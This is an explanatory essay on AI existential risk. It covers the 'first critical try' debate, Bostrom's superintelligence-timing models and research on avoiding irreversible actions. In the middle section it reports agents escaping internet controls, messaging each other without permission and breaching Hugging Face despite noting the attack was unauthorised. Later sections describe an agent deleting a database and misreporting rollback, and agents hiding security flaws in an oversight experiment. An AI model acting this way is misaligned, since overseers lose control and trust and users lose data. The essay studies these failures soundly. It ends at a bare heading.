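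He answers that aerospace engineers begin with a plan that should work for well-understood reasons, and then try to prevent surprises. He thinks AI developers have no such plan, because they understand little of what happens inside their systems. He compares asking them for a safe superintelligence to asking an aerospace engineer for a contagious virus that makes people immortal. The engineer's careful methods wouldn't help, because nobody knows what a working virus would look like. The comparison therefore depends on the claim that AI developers know too little to begin.

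### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on the premises that a dangerously powerful AI would differ greatly from the systems on which developers had tested their methods, and that a failure would be total and too fast for anyone to stop.

| | A failure leaves people in control | A failure ends human control |
|---|---|---|
| The powerful AI is much like those tested | Developers can use ordinary trial and error | Tests are a good guide, but any remaining mistake is final |
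| The powerful AI is very different | Tests mislead developers, who can then correct the mistake | Tests mislead developers, who get no second attempt |

Yudkowsky's case is at the bottom right. A failure could end human control without killing everyone, because people who survived an AI takeover but had no power could not correct it.

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Critics sometimes object that progress will be gradual, so developers will have many attempts. But such a point could arrive through many small improvements, and the critical try could be the last of a long series, because it is "first" only in the sense that no earlier failure would have been final.

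Yudkowsky similarly uses the German invasion of France in 1940 to argue that gradual change helps only if people can notice a problem and act on it in time. France had built the Maginot Line, an expensive chain of forts, to prevent a sudden defeat. Its commanders expected an army to take at least three days to cross the Ardennes forest, and probably a week, which would leave time to send troops. The Germans crossed faster, and France fell. Their battalions arrived one after another, but France couldn't learn from the first and rebuild its defences before the next arrived.

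Another reply is that several superintelligences would exist, and the others would stop any that turned on humanity. If this worked, the second premise would be false. Yudkowsky answers that the plan has to work the first time, and he expects superintelligences to make agreements that exclude humans. Developers could still have good reason to try it, since an extra safeguard can reduce the chance of a final failure even if it gives no one a second attempt.

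### What weaker systems can teach

Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. For example, researchers can build small models of alignment failures and test whether their tools explain what is happening inside a system. Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of equivocating between the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try and the claim that they can learn nothing beforehand.

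Christiano also rejects the first premise. He thinks the likely ways of building AI don't require methods to make one large leap from weak systems to powerful ones. Developers could keep training and checking their systems as the systems became more intelligent. He expects AIs to become useful for alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous, and thinks they could speed up that research considerably.

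He thinks developers can study deception early. If they can't solve it, they will die without discovering the later problems, but if they can, they will be able to study the others. Their late appearance therefore needn't reduce the overall chance of success much. This reply works best if the remaining problems appear one at a time and developers can study each before the next becomes fatal.

In a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems provide information but argues that it won't be enough. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a thief can work out that ten dollars isn't worth stealing. Similarly, an AI that knows it can't defeat humanity has a reason to behave well that may disappear when it becomes stronger. Developers can't test the stronger AI without taking the risk they want to avoid.

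One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay concludes that the disagreement is about how much transfers from weak systems to strong ones, and doubts that anything in the essay would settle it. Another comment compares this to asking whether a business will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, which can't be answered by pointing out that sales bring in money.

Small differences in how well solutions transfer from weaker systems could matter a great deal. Suppose developers must solve ten problems, and each solution they find on weaker systems has a 95 per cent chance of working on the critical one. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten solutions work is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the figure falls to about 11 per cent. Christiano could accept the arithmetic and answer that the solutions won't be independent, or that one failure needn't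 be fatal if other safeguards work.

Despite his optimism about research, Christiano thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance. He also expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. People usually settle technical disputes when a failure forces them to, but here that may not happen until it is too late. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less.

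### Whether safety work could make the first failure worse

A different objection comes from Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling eventually, so it would turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. They argue that AI safety measures may work in the same way:

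1. A safety failure will happen eventually.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.
5. So they shouldn't add the safety measures.

The three philosophers present this as a puzzle about which premise to give up. They count an event as a failure only if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists for aircraft maintenance, because these precautions don't obviously make the instruments or aircraft more dangerous later.

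An optimist can reject the first premise by saying that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment. They also think precision is harder to achieve than destruction. Hitting the centre of a dartboard takes fine control, but a powerful system can cause enormous damage almost at random.

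Someone might instead defend safety measures by arguing that a more serious first failure would teach people more. A climber who slips from four feet may learn nothing, while one who breaks an ankle may change her approach. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks the worse fall would persuade people to stop climbing forever.

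Their own conclusion also depends on what happens after the first failure. Suppose safety measures leave a 10 per cent chance that AI eventually kills all 8 billion people, and otherwise prevent any failure. The expected number of deaths is 800 million. Without the measures, an early failure kills 20,000 people, and developers then carry on. Leaving out the measures is better only if the chance that a later failure kills everyone is below about 10 per cent, and for that people would have to learn a great deal from the early disaster or stop developing AI.

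Cappelen and colleagues could answer that developers who never added safety measures would keep failing early, before AI became powerful enough to kill everyone. But each failure would have to set development back, because otherwise AI would eventually become that powerful. The third premise also doesn't apply to every safety measure. An alarm that reveals dangerous behaviour can make the first visible failure happen earlier, when the system is weaker.

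### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 gave both sides some evidence. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models, mainly an internal research model, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

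The agents were looking for ways to complete their tests, some of which may have had no solution. Many were supposed to work separately but shared information without permission. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Others refused to take part. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the scoring system also checked how they had found it, so much of the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

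OpenAI missed several chances to stop this, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. Those leading the response didn't know how significant the messages were. The tests resumed, and by 8 July agents had found another way to communicate.

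Hugging Face contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the breach the next day. It publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

OpenAI isolated the research model and paused reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it intended to release. It separated risky work from the internet more strictly and began requiring automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning during training and tests that involve tools. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. When OpenAI published its account on 26 August, some research was slowly resuming,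 but its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

Someone who agrees with Christiano can point out that agents escaped their restrictions, cooperated without permission and ignored their own doubts while people could still stop them, so researchers could study the causes. OpenAI found that its existing monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face if it had been running on these tests. It also found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. Developers can learn such things only by examining real systems.

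Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky can point out that the company had useful warnings for weeks and didn't act on them properly. It had the right monitoring software but hadn't applied it, and its first repair removed only a symptom. On 19 July agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI could still stop the tests, but the breach came closer to the Viking problem, in which an error damages the means of correcting it. Nobody knows whether lessons from these agents will apply to an AI that people can't stop.

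The incident alone shouldn't change anyone's view of the main dispute much. Suppose the chance of a recoverable accident before any fatal one is 90 per cent on the gradual view and 70 per cent on Yudkowsky's. Someone who began with equal confidence in both should become only about 56 per cent confident in the gradual view, because such an accident was likely on either view.

Cappelen and colleagues' argument also suggests that, with stronger safeguards, OpenAI might not have had this breach in July and might have first discovered the problem in a more capable model. But by their definition the breach doesn't count as a failure, since nobody died. Monitoring would have revealed the same behaviour without an attack on another company, provided that people acted on the results.

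METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI research groups, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May, which came about eight weeks before the alert that led OpenAI to uncover what its agents were doing. If a future AI went from its first warning signs to taking control in less than eight weeks, a company that responded at the same speed would learn of the danger too late.

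## The lives lost by waiting

When a company pauses its research after an incident such as the Hugging Face breach, it gains time to make its systems safer. Meanwhile, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from disease and ageing. Nobody can restore or replace them. If a safe superintelligence could have saved them, delaying it by a year loses 62 million lives as permanently as a mistaken brain scan would destroy a mind.

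Delay is therefore only partly reversible. A government that waits can still launch a superintelligence next year, but that won't help the people who die in the meantime.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this objection in detail. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares AI development to surgery for severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk adds up until the disease kills them anyway. He thinks this comparison fits better than the one some critics make to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

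### The simplest model

Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without superintelligence, he assumes people have an average of 40 years left, because life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that risk, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

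Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once:

1. Never launching gives people 40 more years.
2. Launching gives them (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average.
3. Launching is better if 1 − *x* is greater than 40 ÷ 1,400, which is 0.029.
4. So launching raises life expectancy if *x* is below 0.971, or about 97 per cent.

At a risk of exactly 97 per cent, launching gives 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is slightly more than 40.

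The limit depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33 per cent. The model also leaves out the possibility of launching later, when the technology might be safer.

### How long to wait

Bostrom next assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage every year. Suppose there are 1,000 people and a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year. If developers launch now, an average of 500 people survive to enjoy very long lives. If they wait a year, about 25 people die before the launch, but the risk falls to 45 per cent. The average number of survivors is then 975 × 0.55, or about 536, so the developers should wait.

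Once the risk has fallen to 10 per cent, launching saves an average of 900 out of 1,000 people. Waiting another year would save only 887 (975 × 0.91), so they should launch.

The full model gives a level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the present yearly death rate, 1/40, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The rate at which safety work reduces the risk is *r*, about 0.105 when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year.

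| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the model, the best wait is longest when safety work moves at an intermediate speed. If the work is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, developers soon finish most of it. Waiting for decades is best only if the starting risk is very high and progress is slow.

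People die during these waits. In the 9.4-year case, about 21 per cent of the people alive at the start die before the launch, which then has a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone still alive.

The model probably overstates how many people die during a short delay, because it gives everyone the same risk every year, whereas people are much more likely to die when they are old. A death rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, over three times the real number. If *m*<sub>0</sub> is the actual rate of about 0.8 per cent, the limit in the 10 per cent row falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. That would make the best wait longer than 9.4 years, although the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

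### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Three further assumptions change the answer. The next table uses figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year.

| What the model includes | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| A 3% yearly discount on future life | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
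| The discount, and life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Both, with extra years gradually losing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, this discounting would lower the highest risk worth taking from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on people caring as much about their thousandth year as about their next one.

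A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, but even an enormous improvement has a limited effect on the best time to launch. Once the future is attractive enough, people mainly want the best chance of reaching it, and launching too early reduces that chance. A large enough improvement also makes discounting a reason to launch sooner, because impatient people don't want to wait for it.

Bostrom also lets each extra year count for less as a life gets longer. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. This adjustment makes launch decisions in the model more cautious, but in the last row of the table developers still launch with an 18 to 21 per cent chance of killing everyone.

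The model treats death as the worst outcome. An AI that kept people alive in misery would be worse, and very long lives would increase the harm. If a miserable 1,400-year life were exactly as bad as a successful one is good, misery would have to be nearly as likely as success to reverse the model's simplest result. More intense suffering could reverse it at a much lower probability.

### Fast development, then a short pause

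Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its abilities to help with the work. Progress would slow down after they solved the easiest problems.

In one version of his model, a system is ready to launch today. Safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months and 25 per cent for the next year. The rate then drops to 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. A starting risk of 50 per cent falls to about 35 per cent after 3.6 months and 26 per cent after 1.3 years, which is the best time to launch.

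In the model, if the system is still five years away, building it sooner is often better. Bostrom sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development followed by a pause before launch. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 5 per cent a year during those five years, the best plan is to build the system immediately if possible, then pause for 1.3 years before launching it.

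The recommended pauses tend to end when the assumed progress slows down. Bostrom chose these rates of progress to illustrate the idea, without any measurements, so the case for a pause of about a year depends on his guess about the burst of progress. The plan also assumes that researchers can safely study a system capable of killing everyone. If Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try, that try may come as soon as researchers switch the system on, and a pause before the launch would begin too late.

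In Bostrom's most realistic model, developers can test the system and adjust their plans, so waiting has a quasi-option value. In the version where the system is ready today and its risk is unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.05 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another version, testing shortens the pause because good results let developers launch sooner. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

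### People alive today and people not yet born

Bostrom's 97 per cent figure is the level of risk at which an immediate launch would stop raising life expectancy. He doesn't call that risk acceptable, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also adopts a person-affecting view, in which acts matter for how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway. In a reply to a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he wouldn't argue that this view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible one.

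Counting future people makes the loss from waiting far larger. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that each second's delay in settling the galaxies near our own loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. This is a weak argument for haste, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades uses up almost none of that time, while extinction loses all of it.

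If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about as much as avoiding that delay. Bostrom therefore concluded that someone who wants the greatest total well-being should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk by that much.

The two papers are consistent, although their advice is very different. *Astronomical Waste* already said that someone with a person-affecting view would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive would die of old age, and the 2026 paper does that calculation.

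Most people probably care to some extent about both people alive today and future generations. One reader of the 2026 paper suggested testing what happens if people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best launch date for people alive today gives them an average of about 910 more years. Accepting 819 years instead would let them wait 19.6 years rather than 9.4, which would cut the risk at launch by about two-thirds, from about 19 per cent to 6.

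Another critic objects that, under the model, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Suppose a medieval alchemist had offered a 3 per cent chance of 1,400-year lives and a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. The simplest model would have favoured accepting the offer, in which case almost certainly nobody alive today would have been born. Bostrom could answer that the later models are more cautious, but they too give no weight to the people who would never exist.

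The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks, in *Full speed ahead!*, that the paper also neglects what people now alive want. He cares about future generations, but the model leaves out that preference because it measures only the length and quality of existing people's lives. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives. He argues that people who want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake may roughly balance those who want an earlier one to save their parents, but this doesn't cover people who simply want humanity to continue.

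Häggström also calls the restriction to a person-affecting view a "deniability clause". He fears that policymakers will treat the paper as advice to hurry, while Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one assumption. There is some evidence for this worry, as Clark (2026) summarised the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Another critic predicted the same misuse, and Bostrom replied that this was plausible, but a careless reading doesn't make the calculation wrong.

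### Who takes the gamble

A heart patient can refuse surgery, and if it goes wrong, only the patient dies. But if an AI company launches a superintelligence, a few people expose everyone to the danger, including those who would have refused.

The acceptable level of risk also varies from person to person. Under the formula above, with safety progress of 10 per cent a year, someone with a life expectancy of five years would do best with a launch once the risk fell below about 65 per cent. Someone with 60 years left would do best to wait until it fell below about 13 per cent. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. He thinks a society that gives extra weight to the worst off has a further reason to hurry.

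Häggström objects that the paper does not address consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030.

Bostrom answers a similar objection by saying that working out the consequences of a choice is separate from deciding who should make it. He expects the decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he wants to know which way people should try to influence it.

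Consent also creates a difficulty for those who want to wait. A dying woman might accept a 20 per cent risk, and a ban would take that choice away from her. But a launch would also endanger billions of people who did not need rescue that year. If developers wait, it is the disease that kills her, and she may still have other treatments. Most people think endangering a healthy person needs a much stronger justification than withholding an experimental treatment that has dangerous side effects for others.

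### Deaths that leave other people alive

The simplest model counts years of life and ignores how the deaths are distributed. One critic imagines a procedure that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Everyone's life expectancy would be 42 years, the same as in a gamble with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 3 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. Most people would find the procedure monstrous, yet it would leave 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild. Anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the gamble is worse.

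Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not, even if the numbers are the same. The lottery would also leave some people with far longer lives than others. These are reasons to judge the two acts differently, but they don't explain why a society's survival should have no moral weight.

People who survive the 170,000 deaths each day can learn from them and keep looking for cures. If launching an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake, whereas a later government could end a pause in AI development that turned out to achieve nothing. Ending the pause couldn't bring back the people who had died in the meantime, but it could prevent more deaths from the same mistake.

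The daily deaths still matter despite this difference. If a successful launch would save everyone who would otherwise die during the next year, a year's delay would lose about 62 million lives. To save as many lives as it loses, the delay would have to reduce the risk of killing all 8 billion people by about 0.8 percentage points. The required reduction is smaller if the launch might fail or if new treatments would take years to reach everybody. It is smaller still for anyone who values humanity's ability to correct its mistakes. But a pause that didn't make the technology safer would only add to the deaths.

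A pause might also be hard to reverse. Bostrom worries that a temporary ban could become permanent, or that the system for enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarian rule. Development might continue secretly in the countries least willing to cooperate. Computer hardware could improve during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden once the pause ended.

He therefore finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra safety work. Such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, and nobody has to build a system to enforce it. But it may be much too short. Bostrom says the leading companies are at most a few months apart, whereas many of his models call for a year or more.

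### Preserving people who are dying

Delaying AI would do less harm if the people who died in the meantime had some chance of being revived. In August 2026, one of the researchers who had surveyed neuroscientists and doctors about brain preservation proposed offering preservation to dying people as an alternative to rushing AI development. A superintelligence that developers had taken the time to make safe might later revive them. The researcher argued that anyone who expects AI to gain almost unlimited power over biology should also take seriously the chance that it could revive a well-preserved brain.

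Bostrom's model supports the idea that a longer pause makes sense when fewer people die during it. For a system that is ready today with a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate before launch falls at once to that of healthy 20-year-olds. With a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3, it grows to 14.9 years. Bostrom was thinking of anti-ageing treatments, and the paper doesn't analyse brain preservation.

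His simpler model of waiting, in which the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, can also include preservation. Suppose doctors preserve everyone who dies before the launch, and a successful superintelligence can revive some of them to live as long as everyone else.

| Chance that a preserved person can be revived | Best wait before launching |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years |
| 25% | about 12 years |
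| 50% | about 17 years |

The doctors' median estimate for an ideal case was close to 25 per cent. At that figure, preservation adds only about three years to the best wait, so it weakens the objection to delay without removing it. The benefit would be much smaller at first because few people use preservation today. Many people die suddenly or far from a hospital, and many others might refuse it. Bostrom has said that progress in preservation would be a good reason to wait longer, but he thinks the social obstacles are formidable.

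Preservation also raises the dispute about copies again. If doctors could repair a preserved brain and restart it, most people would say the patient had survived. But the August proposal suggests that uploading someone from a well-preserved brain may be easier than reversing ageing in a living body. On Olson's view, the upload would be someone else, and the patient would still have died during the delay. As long as the brain stays in storage, though, nobody has to choose between repairing it and scanning it.

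## Designing AI systems to avoid acts they cannot undo

Developers want an AI to avoid destroying things that nobody can restore, but they can't list in advance everything it should leave intact. Someone who asks a robot to carry a box across a room may not think to mention a vase in its path. If the robot's reward depends only on speed, it has no reason to go around the vase.

A ban on every irreversible act would rule out too much. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They instead subtract a penalty for side effects from the agent's reward, so the agent avoids breaking a vase but still breaks eggs if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

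### Penalising states that become unreachable

Their measure, relative reachability, reflects how much an act puts beyond the agent's reach. A state is a complete description of the agent and its surroundings. In the simplest version, *R*(*x*, *y*) is the chance that the agent could get from state *x* to state *y* if it tried. The baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is then:

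average over every state *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

Suppose a robot can stand in two places and a vase is either whole or broken, which makes four states. A robot that has done nothing can reach all four, since it could still break the vase later. Once it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach two of the four, so the penalty is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. Suppose the developers multiply this penalty by 10, and the robot earns 10 points for crossing the room but loses 1 if it goes round the vase. It then scores 9 by going round and 5 by walking through the vase. If making an omelette earned 20 points, breaking an egg would still be worthwhile at the same penalty.

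A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the robot can return to the baseline. After breaking one vase it can't, so breaking ninety-nine more would add no penalty. Relative reachability improves on this only slightly if every state counts equally. Ten vases can be whole or broken in 1,024 combinations. Breaking one leaves 512 within reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all ten leaves only one, for a penalty of 0.999. By the same count, an AI that killed everyone would incur less than twice the penalty for killing one person. Developers could give some states more weight, but they would then have to decide which states matter.

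The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent has a reason to stop others from changing anything. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent takes it away because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is instead a world where the agent never acted, the agent may rescue a vase from the belt, collect its reward and put the vase back to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each act with doing nothing at that moment and simulating what would follow, so that putting a vase on the belt counts as breaking it.

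### Keeping other goals achievable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in what the agent could achieve. Developers give it a main goal and several auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal *i*, *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect if it began with act *a*. The method, attainable utility preservation, gives each act a score:

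reward(*a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(nothing)| ÷ Σ*Q<sub>i</sub>*(nothing)

The weight *λ* determines how cautious the agent is. Suppose a factory robot could take a shortcut that damages a machine.

| Auxiliary goal | Achievable after doing nothing | Achievable after the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Make widgets | 10 | 2 |
| Keep the floor clean | 6 | 6 |
| Stack boxes | 4 | 4 |

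The total change is 8, and dividing by 20 gives 0.4. With *λ* at 0.67, the value in most of the experiments, the penalty is about 0.27. If the shortcut earns 1, its score is 0.73. A slower route that earns 0.9 and damages nothing scores higher.

The robot avoids the damage even though nobody told it that the machine mattered. In small simulated worlds, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that damage tends to obstruct many goals at once. But when *λ* was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and, with it, any chance of achieving the other goals.

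The penalty covers gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes able to achieve more. The simplest version still failed the off-switch test. It compared disabling the switch with waiting one step, after which the agent could still disable it, so the penalty was 1. Comparing disabling the switch with being shut off would have given a penalty of 250. Turner and colleagues suggest simulating several steps ahead so that the agent counts the full difference.

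### Learning from experience what can be undone

Outside a toy world, an agent has no complete list of states. Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed in 2021 that it could learn which changes are irreversible from the order in which things happen. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent trains itself to predict whether a change is more likely than its reverse. It estimates the probability that state *x* came before state *y*, given that both occurred close together. If the probability is above a threshold, the agent treats going from *x* to *y* as irreversible.

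Suppose an AI system's records contain 1,000 pairs of observations in which a door is open in one and shut in the other, and the open door came first in 510 of them. The estimated probability that the open door comes first is 0.51, so shutting the door looks reversible. If 1,000 other pairs show a vase whole and broken, and the whole vase came first in all of them, the estimate is close to 1, and a threshold of 0.9 would rule out breaking the vase.

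The method can mistake what people don't usually do for what they can't do. If people always put on socks before shoes, the agent might conclude that nobody can take the shoes off again. The method also needs examples, and no agent will have records of what followed previous mass scans. *Learning to Undo* (2025) identifies further weaknesses, including a fixed time window that misses slow recoveries and a single threshold for very different situations. The paper's alternative keeps a running estimate of whether the agent gets back to earlier states, and adds a step that rolls back bad moves, which is useful in a simulator but can't reverse a death.

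### From toy worlds to coding agents

Later researchers adapted these ideas to agents built on language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace Turner's auxiliary goals with a panel of reviewers, which can be weaker AI models. Each scores a proposed act and a safe default, and the penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores. The system multiplies it by *λ*, which changes after every decision:

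new *λ* = old *λ* + step size × (loss − target)

The loss is 1 if something bad happens and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5 per cent and a step size of 0.3, a failure raises *λ* by 0.285 and a success lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen successes therefore cancel one failure, which keeps failures near one in twenty.

In the main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A smaller model, called ten times per patch, reviewed each one alongside a few random files.

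| Policy | Flawed patch chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The panel kept failures close to the target, but with a 5 per cent target the agent solved only half as many problems as it did without oversight. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. It becomes stricter after a failure, which would not help if the first failure killed everyone.

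Other researchers sort acts by whether anyone can undo them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, with human approval by default for the upper three. They count an act as exactly restorable only under three conditions:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever the agent acts for can restore it without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

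The researchers drafted classes for 536 software tools with AI help. When one researcher reviewed a sample, also with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Their tests also found that an undo that seems sound can fail. For example, restoring a saved copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work.

Better planning by the agent can't solve all these problems. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that once an agent has done something with no exact inverse, a better model or prompt can't make it easier to put right. If 90 per cent of the steps in a 50-step task are freely reversible, about five are not. Only changes to the tools can reduce that number. Railway made such a change after an agent deleted PocketOS's database, by introducing a 48-hour delay.

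### How agents behave before deleting something

A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out, the same error by an agent with tools may already have changed something permanently. PocketOS got its data back, while the developer whose drive Google's Antigravity wiped may not have. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that the deletion couldn't be rolled back, but he tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data.

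*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents act on a false assumption. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations match the name. The researchers tested 36 older agents on 16 such tasks, varying how much the search revealed.

| What the search returns | How often older agents act |
|---|---|
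| The only matching record | 80% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% |
| One of two records, and a count of two | 54% |
| Both records | 20% |

Many agents therefore had evidence of a second reservation and cancelled the first anyway. Telling agents to do only what the user's words authorised reduced the 54 per cent to 9 per cent, but it also made most agents much less likely to act when there was only one record.

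The newest Claude and GPT models did far better when the search counted a second record. They always looked at it and never cancelled. But being better at following up a warning didn't help when nothing revealed the second record, and they acted in 93 to 100 per cent of those runs.

Telling 13 older agents that they could undo an act also made those that had previously held back act more often. An agent with an undo option should tell the user about any doubt while the act can still be reversed, but 11 of the 12 agents that acted did this in at most half of the runs in which they acted. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports a related failure, in which agents do something irreversible and then claim to have refused.

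### Asking for help before a fatal mistake

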